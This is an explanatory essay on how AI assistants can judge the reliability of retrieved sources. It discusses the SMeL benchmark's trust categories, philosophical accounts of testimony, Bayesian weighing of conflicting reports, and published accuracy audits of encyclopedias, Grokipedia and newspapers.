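# Sorting Sources by Trust for AI Assistants: Three Categories and Why Reliability Depends on Context

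## What are the three categories, and what should an assistant do with each?

AI assistants that search the web have to evaluate sources, which means deciding how far to believe a text based on what they know about where it came from. *The SMeL Test*, a paper by the Harvard researchers Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), proposes sorting sources into three categories (trustworthy, potentially trustworthy and objectively untrustworthy), with a rule about which to prefer and which to ignore. SMeL stands for Synthetic Media Literacy, and the scheme is the basis for a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers can compare AI models.

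A factual assistant is an AI system that someone has asked for true information. ChatGPT is one when a user asks how many people live in Lagos, but not when the user asks for a limerick. The system is built on a language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. The model can answer from what it learned in training. For anything recent or obscure, the usual method is retrieval, in which software fetches documents that look relevant and adds them to the model's input before it writes its answer.

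Early retrieval systems mostly drew on small, vetted databases, whereas a web assistant gets whatever the search returns. Ahdritz and Kleiman recall the case of Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear above search results. In 2024, shortly after their full release, some of these summaries advised people to add glue to their pizza and to eat rocks. The advice apparently came from joking posts on the forum Reddit and from articles in The Onion, a satirical newspaper. The search had found pages on the right topic, but the model repeated their claims as fact.

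### Sources and claims

A source is the person, publication, website or document that a claim comes from. A claim is a single statement that is either true or false. A source's reliability is the share of its factual claims of a stated kind that are true. If 97 of every 100 dates in an encyclopedia are right, its reliability on dates is 97 per cent, and a reader has good grounds to expect the next date to be right, though it may still be wrong.

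*Whose Facts Win?* (2026), a study of how language models choose between conflicting documents, distinguishes the credibility of a source from the credibility of its message, and isolates source credibility by making the conflicting facts equally plausible. It also uses Fogg and Tseng's 1999 distinction between presumed credibility, which rests on general assumptions about a source, such as that newspapers check their facts, and reputed credibility, which rests on what third parties report about it. A scheme with three broad categories relies mostly on presumed credibility, because it usually judges a source by its type rather than its individual record.

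The source hardly matters when a reader can check the claim itself. Scientific American's *How Anime Fans Stumbled upon a Mathematical Proof* describes an example from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a bad reputation. In 2011, users were discussing an animated series whose 14 episodes viewers could watch in any order. Someone asked how few episodes one could watch to see every possible order, allowing the orders to overlap. An anonymous user replied with a lower limit, and a proof of it, that mathematicians did not have.

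Seven years later three mathematicians checked the argument and wrote it up. Anonymous 4chan Poster, Houston and colleagues (2018), in *A lower bound on the length of the shortest superpattern*, show that for n episodes the viewer needs at least

n! + (n − 1)! + (n − 2)! + n − 3

where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The proof keeps three running tallies: the orders seen so far, the families of rotated orders completed, and certain larger loops of orders entered. It then shows that any k further episodes raise the combined total by at most k. A reader can try a small case by hand. With three episodes the formula gives 6 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 9, and the nine-episode sequence 1-2-3-1-2-1-3-2-1 does contain all six orders. The author's anonymity made no difference to any of this, because everything one needed in order to check the argument was on the page.

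Most factual claims, such as "the institute has a budget of $11 billion," can't be verified from the text alone. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) draws on research showing that people judge the source when they aren't competent to judge the content, and that they look at who made a claim when it conflicts with what they already think. An assistant reading retrieved pages usually can't judge the content either, because, as Ahdritz and Kleiman point out, people use retrieval precisely where they don't expect the model to know the answer already.

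Sorting by source is a coarse substitute for checking, because a single rating has to cover everything the source publishes. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) reports that an earlier benchmark, Learn2Discern, had already noted that a source's credibility depends partly on the claim.

### The three categories and their rule

In this scheme, a **trustworthy** source, such as an encyclopedia or a respected news organisation, puts its factual claims through editorial review, and readers can almost always believe them. Editorial review means that someone other than the author checks the text before publication and can require changes or stop it. The label covers only factual accuracy, so a trustworthy source may still have a political lean.

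A **potentially trustworthy** source is one "likely to host jokes, anecdotes, and ideologically motivated misinformation". This category includes forums, blogs and social media platforms where users write most of the content. The description gives only reasons for distrust and omits the sound information that presumably explains the word "trustworthy" in the name.

An **objectively untrustworthy** source is either fictional or completely unattributed. Ahdritz and Kleiman give fan fiction and political manifestos as examples.

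The rule is that a helpful assistant "should prefer trustworthy sources to others and should categorically ignore objectively untrustworthy ones". The preference only matters when there are at least two sources, because the assistant uses a lone source by default. But it must ignore an untrustworthy source even when there is no other. If the only page with an answer is fan fiction, the assistant has to behave as though the page were not there. This will normally mean abstaining, or declining to answer because the available evidence is not good enough. In the benchmark, the model abstains by writing "I don't know".

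This rule doesn't cover the case where the only page that answers the question is a Reddit thread. The assistant should prefer an encyclopedia, but the search didn't turn one up. The benchmark is stricter than the rule, because its prompts instruct the model to "discard those that are less trustworthy", not just to prefer the better ones. In one task the model writes a summary from two documents, each with a fact the other lacks, and the unreliable document is sometimes from Reddit. The model then loses marks for using the Reddit fact even though nothing contradicts it, so the scoring treats a potentially trustworthy source as one to ignore. That may be a fair way to test whether a model can follow instructions, but a working assistant with this policy would miss a good deal of true information that exists mainly on forums, such as why a particular dishwasher makes a particular noise.

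### Seven sources and an invented institute

To build the benchmark, Ahdritz and Kleiman chose seven sample sources and ranked them in roughly descending order of trust. The third column below shows how their definitions apply to each source, and the fourth gives the source's role in the tests.

| Source | What it is | Category by the definitions | Part in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia Britannica | Academic encyclopedia | Trustworthy | Reliable source |
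| New York Times | Well-regarded newspaper | Trustworthy | Reliable source |
| Wikipedia | Online encyclopedia that volunteers write | Unclear | Reliable source |
| Reddit | Casual, moderated forum | Potentially trustworthy | Unreliable source |
| 4chan | Anonymous, unmoderated forum, often inflammatory or satirical | Potentially trustworthy | Objectively untrustworthy source |
| fanfiction.net | Site for semi-fictional stories, often based on popular media | Objectively untrustworthy | Objectively untrustworthy source |
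| "Unknown" | Rambling, conspiratorial texts with no attribution | Objectively untrustworthy | Objectively untrustworthy source |

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the documents attributed to the seven outlets, imitating each outlet's style, and each document carries a matching web address. The government agencies, crimes and natural disasters they describe were invented so that a model could not remember facts about them. If a model gives the budget of one of these agencies, the figure must have come from a document in front of it.

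One of these agencies is an institute for disability prevention and rehabilitation. The encyclopedia-style article describes its research programmes and public education campaigns in a flat tone, and gives its annual budget as $11 billion. The other document is a short story in which a woman named Clara learns from her daughter that the agency has finally called. She remembers reading somewhere that the institute had a "staggering" annual budget of $9.5 billion, and thinks that with so much money, it could surely do something for her son.

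The model then has to state the institute's budget, and under the rule the answer is $11 billion. An encyclopedia outranks a story, and the assistant should not weigh the story at all. If Clara's story were the only document to mention a budget, the right answer would be "I don't know". A reply that gave both figures would count as wrong, even if it explained where each came from, because the instructions require exactly one answer. This requirement is a little artificial, since a careful librarian might well mention both figures, but it forces the model to choose.

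The two numbers are deliberately close, so a model can only choose between $11 billion and $9.5 billion by considering the source of each. If the budget in the story had been nine dollars, a model could have rejected it as absurd without considering where it came from.

### Where the definitions strain

The clear cases are easy to sort, and that may be enough for a benchmark. Ahdritz and Kleiman wanted pairs of sources so far apart in quality that nobody could dispute which one to believe. But the definitions cause problems when used as instructions for sorting the whole web, even within Ahdritz and Kleiman's own list of seven.

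Wikipedia is the hardest source to place. The definition of a trustworthy source covers both process (editorial review) and outcome (the claims are almost always right), and a source can meet one condition without the other. Wikipedia fails on process because anyone can change most pages, the changes usually appear at once, and other volunteers check them later, if at all. Wikipedia's explanatory essay *Wikipedia is not a reliable source* tells editors not to cite one article in support of another, partly because errors can go unnoticed for months or even years. The essay is volunteers' advice rather than official policy, and it is partly about circular citation, so it does not show that a typical article is wrong. Still, a site where users write the content fits the description of a potentially trustworthy source almost word for word. Ahdritz and Kleiman nevertheless rank it third and use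 it as a reliable source throughout. If they are right to, it must be because Wikipedia is accurate enough regardless of its process, which would make editorial review unnecessary to the definition.

4chan has the opposite problem. Ahdritz and Kleiman describe it as a forum, and forums are potentially trustworthy. Yet they use it as one of the three sources in the task where the model sees a single objectively untrustworthy source and ought to abstain. Judging by the descriptions, 4chan differs from Reddit in moderation and tone, neither of which appears in the definitions. 4chan's anonymous posts could be called unattributed, but most Reddit users also go by invented names, and the scheme does not demote them for it. An assistant that categorically ignored 4chan would also have ignored the proof about the 14 episodes, which was the best known lower limit in 2018.

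Writers of manifestos very often sign them, since the signatures are much of the purpose. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein signed one in 1955 about the danger of nuclear weapons. Eighteen West German nuclear scientists, including Otto Hahn and Werner Heisenberg, later signed another against arming their country's army with such weapons. A signed manifesto is an argument by known people with a known purpose, so it fits better with the blogs than with fictional or unattributed text. Elsewhere in the paper, Ahdritz and Kleiman write of "unattributed manifestos", which is probably what they meant here too.

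The most serious problem is that the definition of "objectively untrustworthy" combines two unrelated defects, "fictional" and "unattributed." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that "Sherlock Holmes was a brilliant detective" seems at best true in a work of fiction, as opposed to true outright. The same goes for the $9.5 billion in Clara's story, which the story's author never offered as a fact about the world. Philosophers disagree about some cases. *Fictions that don’t tell the truth* grants that some fictions appear to make claims about the actual world, and concludes that such statements can mislead but can never be lies. This disagreement makes little practical difference to an assistant. Some details in a novel are accurate, perhaps the street names, but the author has vouched for none of them, and the reader cannot tell from the novel alone which ones to trust.

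An unattributed text may be sincere, but it has no known author to hold responsible. The philosopher Goldberg (2013) argues that when an assertion is anonymous, most or all of the ways people police one another's assertions disappear, so hearers are entitled to expect less of the speaker. This is a reason for caution, but a weaker one than the reason against relying on fiction, because it goes away if someone traces the text to its author. The assistant can then judge the text like any other. A short story's contents are still not testimony when its author is known.

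Whether a document is unattributed also depends partly on what the reader knows, as the benchmark accidentally illustrates. To check their synthetic documents, Ahdritz and Kleiman ran one task on real news, pairing Reuters reports with articles from websites that Wikipedia and the fact-checking organisation Politifact had marked as unreliable. They call the articles from the flagged sites "potentially trustworthy", a gentler label than they give fan fiction, which isn't meant to deceive. The results list the same articles under "Unknown", the name of the least trusted of the seven sources, even though the articles had publishers and were included because of who those publishers were.

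## When does a source's word justify belief?

Philosophers use the word "testimony" for anything that one person presents to another as true, whether in a courtroom, over dinner or on a web page. People learn most of what they know from testimony, including their own dates of birth. Philosophers disagree about what justifies believing it.

To compare the answers, suppose someone wants to know when a footbridge in a small town opened. A map from the end of 1919 doesn't show the bridge and a map from the start of 1931 does, so it opened in one of the eleven years from 1920 to 1930. A search finds only one page, on a stranger's personal website, that gives the year as 1926 and cites no record.

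### Experience or default trust

David Hume, in *Of Miracles* (1748), argues that people believe witnesses only because experience has shown their reports to be mostly right; "we are accustomed to find a conformity between them" and the facts. Experience also shows that people have fairly good memories, tend to tell the truth and feel ashamed when caught lying, which is why reports so often match the facts. For Hume, trust in a report should therefore depend on how often that kind of report has been right about that kind of fact. His example of an unreliable kind is gossip about marriages. In country towns, two young people of similar rank can hardly meet twice before the neighbours report that they will marry. Everyone enjoys being first with such news, so sensible people wait for confirmation before believing it.

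For the footbridge, a follower of Hume would ask how often dates on pages like this one have proved right. The answer may depend on whether the page is compared with personal websites, local history websites or pages that cite no record, and hardly any reader has checked enough dates on any of these to know how often they are wrong.

C. A. J. Coady (1992) based his case against Hume on how little of this checking people do. Hume's position is called reductionism because it reduces trust in testimony to perception and memory. Shogenji (2006) presents Coady's case as a dilemma in *A Defense of Reductionism about Testimonial Justification of Beliefs*. If the experience that supports testimony includes facts a person learned from other people, the reductionist argument is circular. If it includes only what she has observed herself, there is far too little of it. Coady points out that many people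 have never seen a baby born, and most have never examined the circulation of the blood or the geography of the world.

Faulkner (1998), in *David Hume's Reductionist Epistemology of Testimony*, defends Hume by arguing that critics have misunderstood which regularities he had in mind, and that knowledge of human nature is what justifies believing testimony. Hume's remark about memory and shame supports that reading. But Shogenji, who also sides with Hume, admits that the dilemma comes back, because much of anyone's view of human nature is hearsay too. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more optimistic about how much evidence is available. A small child can usually see what a speaker is talking about, such as the cat or the toy under the piano, and can see that the speaker sees it too, so the child soon has a stock of checked reports. Goldman doesn't press the point, and it helps less with the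 footbridge, because accurate reports about things in plain view are weak evidence that web pages about the 1920s are reliable.

Thomas Reid, another Scottish philosopher of the time, thought that people start out trusting others and that experience only limits this trust. In his *Inquiry* (1764), part of *The Philosophy of Reid*, he describes two matching natural tendencies, one to tell the truth and the other to believe what we are told. He says that even the greatest liars tell the truth far more often than they lie: "where they lie once, they speak truth a hundred times". He argues that if trust grew out of experience, small children would be the most sceptical people, when they are plainly the least.

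That is a good argument about how trust begins, but it doesn't show that the trust is warranted, since children will believe almost anything. Burge (1993), a later philosopher whom Goldman discusses, holds that a person is entitled to accept whatever someone presents intelligibly as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to.

Another argument for default trust is that an interpreter must trust testimony before she can understand it. To work out what a foreign word means, she apparently has to assume that speakers mostly use it truthfully. Shogenji replies that she can treat their truthfulness as a hypothesis rather than assuming it. To test whether "amer" means bitter, she can hypothesize both that it does and that speakers are generally truthful, then watch whether people use the word when they taste things she finds bitter. If they do, both hypotheses gain support.

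The standard example in favour of default trust is a lost traveller who follows a stranger's directions and seems right to do so. Shogenji's Humean answer is that the traveller draws on her past experience with other strangers. On either view, she has better grounds for belief than the reader of the footbridge page. The stranger probably knows the area and gains nothing by lying. Whoever wrote the page may never have seen the bridge, and if the site earns money from advertising, it has a reason to post a date whether or not anyone has checked it. Default trust applies only to what someone presents as true, so it does not cover a short story that mentions the bridge.

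The two views are closer in practice than they look. Reid accepts that experience teaches people when to withhold trust, and that testimony can be far stronger than it naturally is when there are many witnesses of good character with no stake in the matter. Without other evidence, Reid would believe 1926, and Hume would believe it about as strongly as is justified by how accurate similar pages have been.

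### What a layperson can check

Goldman leaves the dispute about defaults open because what a hearer learns about a speaker can outweigh any default. A woman resting in a parked car with her eyes closed might believe a man who describes the passing traffic, but she loses her reason to believe him when she opens her eyes and sees that he is wearing a blindfold. Defaults also don't help when two sources contradict each other, since a hearer can't accept both.

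Suppose the search had also found the county record office's catalogue, which gives 1924. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between rival experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Most of these also help in choosing between rival web pages.

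A layperson usually can't judge the premises of an expert's argument, but she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none, which is some sign of who knows more. Goldman warns that speed and polish are poor signs, because good coaching can produce them. If the catalogue cites the council's minutes and the stranger cites nothing, that counts in favour of 1924 even for a reader who never opens the minutes.

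Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Nobody appears to have a stake in the age of the footbridge, so this kind of evidence doesn't help here.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, though it isn't obvious how a layperson could compile one without already knowing the answers. He answers that some claims become easy to check later. Ordinary people today can't tell whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. A resident of the town could similarly check the stranger's website by comparing its other dates with the plaques on the buildings.

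A reader needs some knowledge to use all of this, such as that record offices keep council minutes or that one diploma means more than another.

### Competence and sincerity

When someone reports a miracle, Hume weighs the event against the chance that the witness should "either deceive or be deceived". Testimony can go wrong in these two ways, so a reliable informant normally needs both competence, the ability and opportunity to get the matter right, and sincerity, saying what one believes. Whoever wrote the footbridge page may be sincere but have confused the year work began with the year the bridge opened.

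Publishers can support both qualities. Editorial review mainly helps competence, because a second person may catch what the author missed, but it also makes fabrication riskier. Corrections fix errors after publication and leave a public record of how often the publisher gets things wrong. Readers who trust a newspaper less because it prints corrections may be distrusting the better paper. A named author has a reputation to lose, which Hume wanted in a witness, and readers can look up the author's training and past work. Legal liability can add a financial penalty for some falsehoods, such as wrongly calling a builder a fraud, but not for others, such as giving the wrong opening date for a footbridge.

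With enough of this support, a publication can be more reliable than its writers. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, imagines a careless tax adviser whose boss regularly audits his work. A client can rely on the tax return without trusting the adviser. Pritchard also borrows the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches evolution well because it is her job, though she believes none of it. He thinks a pupil who found out would feel betrayed, but grants that her pupils can and should rely on what she tells them. So a source's statements can be reliable because the source is sincere or because something else, such as a good syllabus, keeps them accurate.

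Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have mental mechanisms that guard against accidental and deliberate misinformation, and that these keep communication worthwhile despite the risk. A reader can check whether the speaker is competent and honest, or whether the content fits with what the reader already knows. In the footbridge example, the two maps let the reader check the content and rule out a date of 1826, whoever wrote the page. But the reader can't use the maps to choose between 1924 and 1926. That choice depends on which speaker to trust, as does the choice between the two budgets in Ahdritz and Kleiman's benchmark.

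### A worked calculation

Bayes' rule combines both checks. It starts with the probability of each possible answer before any reports arrive, multiplies each probability by the chance of getting these exact reports if that answer were true, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

At the start, the eleven years are equally likely, at 1/11 or about 0.09 each. Suppose source A, the catalogue, is right 95 per cent of the time and source B, the stranger's page, is right 60 per cent of the time. These figures are illustrative, not measured. Each source's errors are spread evenly over the ten wrong years, so A gives any particular wrong year with probability 0.05/10 = 0.005, and B with probability 0.40/10 = 0.04. The sources err independently. A gives 1924 and B gives 1926.

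| If the bridge opened in | Chance that A gives 1924 | Chance that B gives 1926 | Both together | Probability after the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1924 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.0380 | 0.89 |
| 1926 | 0.005 | 0.60 | 0.0030 | 0.07 |
| One of the other nine years | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.0002 each, 0.0018 in all | 0.04 |

The starting probability is the same for every year, so it cancels. The joint chances add up to 0.0428, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The reader should answer 1924, but with slightly less confidence than the 0.95 that A alone would justify.

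If only B's report is available, the probability of 1926 rises from 0.09 to 0.60, and the probability of each of the other ten years falls to 0.04. An assistant that gave 1926 as the answer would be wrong two times in five, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Still, 1926 is fifteen times as likely as any other single year. A reader who ignored B's report because better sources exist somewhere would again have to treat all eleven years as equally likely.

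The calculation also gives a precise meaning to the rule that an assistant should ignore fiction. If a novelist picks a year without regard to the facts, the novel is as likely to contain 1926 when that year is wrong as when it is right, so reading it shouldn't change the probability the assistant gives to 1926. Ignoring a source loses no information only when the source is that uninformative, and a forum that is right 60 per cent of the time is far more informative.

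Odds make the effect of each report easier to see. B's report multiplies the odds on its year by 0.60/0.04, which is 15, and A's by 0.95/0.005, which is 190. Starting from odds of 1 to 10, the probability is 0.60 after B's report and 0.95 after A's, as before. If a claim starts at 1 to 1,000 instead, the same multipliers raise its probability to only about 16 per cent on A's word and 1.5 per cent on B's. The content check therefore enters the calculation through the starting odds. This agrees with Hume, who quotes a Roman saying about stories too strange to believe even from Cato.

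Much depends on the assumption that errors are spread evenly. Suppose instead that B makes the same common mistake every time B is wrong, answering 1926, perhaps because a different bridge nearby has a plaque with that year on it. B is still right 60 per cent of the time, but now gives 1926 in 40 per cent of the cases where the true year is something else. The multiplier therefore drops from 15 to 1.5, and B's report raises the probability of 1926 only from 9 to 13 per cent.

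### When two reports count as two

Suppose that a second personal website, as accurate as the first, also gives 1926. If the two authors worked separately, each report multiplies the odds by 15. Together they raise the probability of 1926 to 0.96, slightly higher than A's report could alone. Even if A gives 1924, 1926 is still slightly more probable, at 0.53 against 0.45. If the second author copied the first, the second page adds no evidence, and the probability of 1926 stays at 0.60 without A's report and 0.07 if A gives 1924.

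Goldman proves the general point. Let X and Y be two people who both believe a hypothesis H. Their combined effect on the odds is

[P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)]

If Y blindly follows X, a guru, Y will agree with X whether or not H is true, so the second bracket is 1 ÷ 1 and Y's agreement adds no weight. The same holds for a follower who agrees only 80 per cent of the time, if that rate is the same whether or not H is true. Y's agreement adds weight only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. That might be because Y looked at separate evidence, or examined X's reasons and was ready to reject them.

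Even partial copying makes a second report much weaker evidence. Suppose the second author copies the first author half the time and otherwise investigates with the usual 60 per cent accuracy. He will repeat a correct 1926 with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.80, and an incorrect one with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.52. His report multiplies the odds that 1926 is correct by about 1.5, which raises its probability from 0.60 to 0.70. A fully independent report would have raised it to 0.96. Search results include many pages whose authors took their facts from one another, so an assistant that counts them as independent sources will be badly overconfident.

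Goldman concludes that a smaller group of experts can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger group is often a bad idea, but objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Copying does seem informative in at least one kind of case. If a careful editor reprints only from sources that have served her well, a reader who doesn't know how accurate a source is can learn something about it from her choice to reprint it. Once the reader knows how accurate the source is, the reprint adds nothing.

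### Pritchard's case against generative AI

A language model may have written the stranger's page, and the assistant that retrieves the page is also a source for its user. Pritchard argues that generative AI is not a trustworthy source of information at all. He grants that it is generally reliable, meaning that its output is very likely to be accurate, so better scores on factual tests would not answer his objection.

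Pritchard begins with the trust people place in one another, which requires at least that an informant believe the information they present. In his view, generative AI imitates human reasoning without understanding the words it produces, so it can't believe them, and this kind of trust doesn't apply to it any more than to a thermometer. He acknowledges that some researchers dispute the point about understanding. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as increasingly able to pursue epistemic goals autonomously, and emphasizes their reliability and calibration. But even if Pritchard is right, little follows about what to believe, since people learn the temperature from thermometers and the creationist's pupils learn about evolution.

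His second argument, about people's trust in objects, is harder to dismiss. He holds that this trust requires safety, meaning that the object could not easily fail. A parachute that nearly jams on every jump but still opens 99 per cent of the time is reliable, yet nobody should trust it. On this view, knowledge requires safety too. Someone who believes that her lottery ticket has lost, purely because the odds were so long, is almost certainly right. But she could easily have been wrong, so she doesn't know that it has lost until she reads the result in a respected newspaper.

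Pritchard argues that generative AI fails the test because it sometimes fabricates facts and even the references that support them. It gives true answers by default, but it could easily give false ones. He attributes the fabrications to what the historian Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference". When a user objects to a false answer, the system usually withdraws it at once, and Pritchard takes this as a sign that the system is neither honestly confused nor deceitful.

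The parachute example doesn't prove much, because a 1 per cent chance of death is reason enough not to jump, whatever the mechanism. The lottery is a better example, and it also shows that safety leaves out error rates. Newspapers quite possibly misprint numbers more often than one ticket in many millions wins, so someone who only wanted to be wrong as rarely as possible might do better to rely on the odds than on the newspaper. Safety may well be what separates knowledge from a good bet, but an assistant choosing between 1924 and 1926 needs to know how often its sources are wrong.

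The evidence for indifference is also fairly weak. A quick retraction fits confusion as well, since a student who has honestly muddled two dates will back down when the teacher objects. Pritchard's other main evidence is that changes to an image too small for the human eye to see can ruin a system's description of it, but the work he cites is from 2019, many generations of models ago. His better point is that the errors are hard to predict. A source with an average accuracy of 95 per cent may be much less accurate on the question at hand, and if nobody can predict where it is less accurate, the average is a poor guide to the next answer.

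He allows that a user who checks an AI's answer against independent evidence can come to know that it is true. Editorial review provides a similar check for a newspaper. An assistant that answers "1924" and links to the catalogue entry gives its user a way to check the date, provided that the user opens the link. The argument is strongest against an answer that comes from the model's training alone, and against a footbridge page that a model wrote and nobody read before it went online.

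## How accurate are encyclopedias, newspapers, forums and anonymous texts when checked?

The accuracy figures in the footbridge example were made up. Real figures are harder to get because someone has to check many claims against something more reliable than the source itself. Ahdritz and Kleiman write that the factual claims of a trustworthy source can "almost always be trusted", but they define the term without giving a number. Researchers have audited encyclopedias and newspapers for decades, and their results depend heavily on what they count as an error and whether they count errors per article or per claim.

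### Wikipedia and Britannica

The best-known comparison appeared in Nature in December 2005. Its news staff chose 50 scientific subjects, took the entry on each from the Wikipedia and Encyclopædia Britannica websites, and sent each pair to an expert without saying which entry was which. Forty-two experts returned usable reviews. They looked for factual errors, critical omissions and misleading statements, and the journalists counted the problems they reported.

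Wikipedia had 162 inaccuracies, about four per entry, and Britannica had 123, about three per entry. Only eight were serious, such as misinterpreting an important concept, and these were split evenly between the two encyclopedias. The worst entries were on the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev, where a historian of science found 19 errors in Wikipedia and 8 in Britannica. Those two entries account for 11 of the 39 extra inaccuracies in Wikipedia, so a slightly different choice of subjects could have changed the gap considerably.

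Britannica's editors replied three months later with *Fatally Flawed* (2006), which calls the research invalid and demands a retraction. Some of its objections concern what counts as an error. One reviewer wanted the entry on the Nobel Prize to mention that Carl von Ossietzky received the 1935 peace prize in 1936, which Britannica had included in its biography of him. Another marked the name of the Italian town Crotone as a misspelling, though the US Board on Geographic Names prefers that spelling. Other objections concern the text that reviewers saw. The reviewer of the lipids entry received only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article, and then listed omissions. The entry on the aldol reaction combined two articles, joined by a passage that Britannica says Nature's editors wrote.

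Nature (2006) refused to retract. It agreed that nobody had checked the reviewers' claims, but argued that the reviewers' mistakes would have affected both encyclopedias equally, because the reviewers didn't know which entry came from which. It had also used excerpts from both encyclopedias. In a longer reply, Nature accepted that splicing text for the aldol entry may have confused the reviewer, but noted that two of the four inaccuracies in that entry were plain errors of fact.

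Blinding is a good answer to the complaint about unchecked reviewers, but a weaker one to the complaint about splicing, which could have added errors on one side only. The four-to-three ratio is therefore not very secure, but it matters less here than the absolute number of errors. Britannica disputed fewer than half of the 123 points against it. Even if it was right about all of those, at least 62 inaccuracies remain, or about one and a half per entry, in an encyclopedia at the top of Ahdritz and Kleiman's ranking.

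The reviewers could also be wrong. Britannica had called Mendeleev the 17th child in his family, Wikipedia apparently had him as the 14th, and the reviewer said he was the 13th. Britannica replied that he may have been the 13th or the 14th, which means its own entry was still wrong but Wikipedia's might have been right.

Nature didn't count how many claims the entries made, so its figures don't give either encyclopedia's reliability. Kräenbring and colleagues (2014) came closer to measuring reliability in *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia*. They compared Wikipedia's information on 100 drugs from the medical curriculum with standard pharmacology textbooks. They found that 99.7 per cent of it agreed with the textbooks, but that Wikipedia included only about 84 per cent of the textbook information. Drugs that every medical student studies probably get more attention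 from editors than most subjects do, so 99.7 per cent is likely to be near the top of Wikipedia's range for accuracy.

Two other comparisons had similar results. In 2006 the historian Roy Rosenzweig examined 25 Wikipedia biographies of Americans and found factual errors in only four. In 2007 the German computing magazine c't checked the results for 56 search terms in four digital encyclopedias and found no more errors in Wikipedia than in its commercial rivals. The case for putting Wikipedia in the first category rests on comparisons like these.

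### An encyclopedia that an AI writes

Grokipedia looks like an encyclopedia but lacks human review. Elon Musk launched this AI-written rival to Wikipedia on 27 October 2025, with 885,279 entries. An assistant that sorted sources by type could easily put it in the same category as Britannica.

Much of Grokipedia came from Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (2025), a large-scale comparison of the two sites, found that 56 per cent of the Grokipedia articles it covered were derived from Wikipedia under its free licence, and that these were on average 90 per cent similar to the originals. The other articles were 3.2 times as likely as the matching Wikipedia articles to cite a source that Wikipedia's editors consider "generally unreliable", and 13 times as likely to cite one that the editors have blacklisted. Grokipedia had 42 citations of the Nazi website Stormfront and Wikipedia had none, although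 42 is a tiny number for a site of that size.

The pattern seems to have lasted. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) compares citations in 1,000 matched pairs of heavily revised articles and, in a later check from September 2026, in 200 pairs on core topics. Grokipedia cited proportionally fewer academic and news sources in both sets. Its share of academic citations was lower in 69 per cent of the heavily revised pairs and 88 per cent of the core pairs.

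Bad citations are a reason to suspect errors, but they don't show how many there are. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) checked Grokipedia against Wikipedia on 1,000 of the most-edited Wikipedia subjects that Grokipedia also covers. A small OpenAI model extracted up to ten factual claims from each Grokipedia article and compared them with the Wikipedia article on the same subject. Wikipedia supported 79.1 per cent of the claims and contradicted 1.8 per cent, and the remaining 19.1 per cent couldn't be settled.

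A contradiction rate of 1.8 per cent is low, but the test favoured Grokipedia. Wikipedia served as the answer key, so any mistake that Grokipedia had copied from Wikipedia counted as correct. Saeed and Razniewski partly dealt with this by running a second check against 133 vetted websites that excluded Wikipedia. The contradiction rate hardly changed, at 1.7 per cent, while the unsettled share rose to 24.9 per cent. The model that did the judging may also have reported too many contradictions. When a person rechecked 99 of its verdicts against Wikipedia, they found only 24 contradictions where the model had found 33.

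Grokipedia's known error rate is therefore small, but its articles in this sample averaged more than 7,000 words, and the checkers could not confirm a good deal of that material. Human review would be most useful for those unconfirmed claims. Saeed and Razniewski also ran the same test on articles from their own system, which a language model writes entirely from memory. Wikipedia supported 86.0 per cent of the claims in those articles and contradicted 0.8 per cent. They designed both the system and the test, which gave their system an advantage, but doing worse than a model that could not look anything up is still a poor result for Grokipedia.

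### Newspapers

Most audits of newspapers rely on the people named in stories to identify errors. Mitchell Charnley of the University of Minnesota started this practice in 1936, when he mailed 1,000 cuttings from three Minneapolis dailies to people mentioned in them and asked what was wrong. According to a review by Stray, 46 per cent of the returned stories contained errors. Later American studies found errors in 41 to 61 per cent of stories.

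The 61 per cent figure comes from Scott Maier's 2005 study, the largest of them. AJR, a journalism magazine, dates the study's data to 2002 and 2003. Maier took 4,800 stories from 14 American newspapers, sent each to one of its main sources with a questionnaire, and got 3,287 replies. The 61 per cent includes stories that the source considered accurate but misleading. Plain factual errors, such as a wrong name or date, appeared in 48 per cent of stories.

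*News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) breaks down the American errors by type. The people named in the stories also rated each error from 1 (minor) to 7 (major).

| Factual error | Share of US stories | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Misquotation | 21.0% | 3.0 |
| Wrong headline | 14.7% | 3.1 |
| Wrong number | 12.9% | 2.8 |
| Misspelling | 10.0% | 1.9 |
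| Wrong job title | 8.5% | 2.6 |
| Wrong name | 3.4% | 3.1 |
| Wrong date | 2.2% | 3.1 |
| Wrong address | 1.7% | 3.3 |

Most of these errors are small. The average severity was 2.8, and in a 2009 Irish survey that Porlezza and colleagues describe, only 3.4 per cent of 134 respondents called the errors they found serious or very serious. But an error that seems minor to the person quoted may matter to someone who wants a fact. A wrong number might not bother a mayor whose views the story reports fairly, but someone who asked an assistant for that number would get a wrong answer. One story in eight had a wrong number. The benchmark's questions about invented agencies all ask for numbers, such as a budget or a count of employees, which are among the more error-prone kinds of fact in real newspapers.

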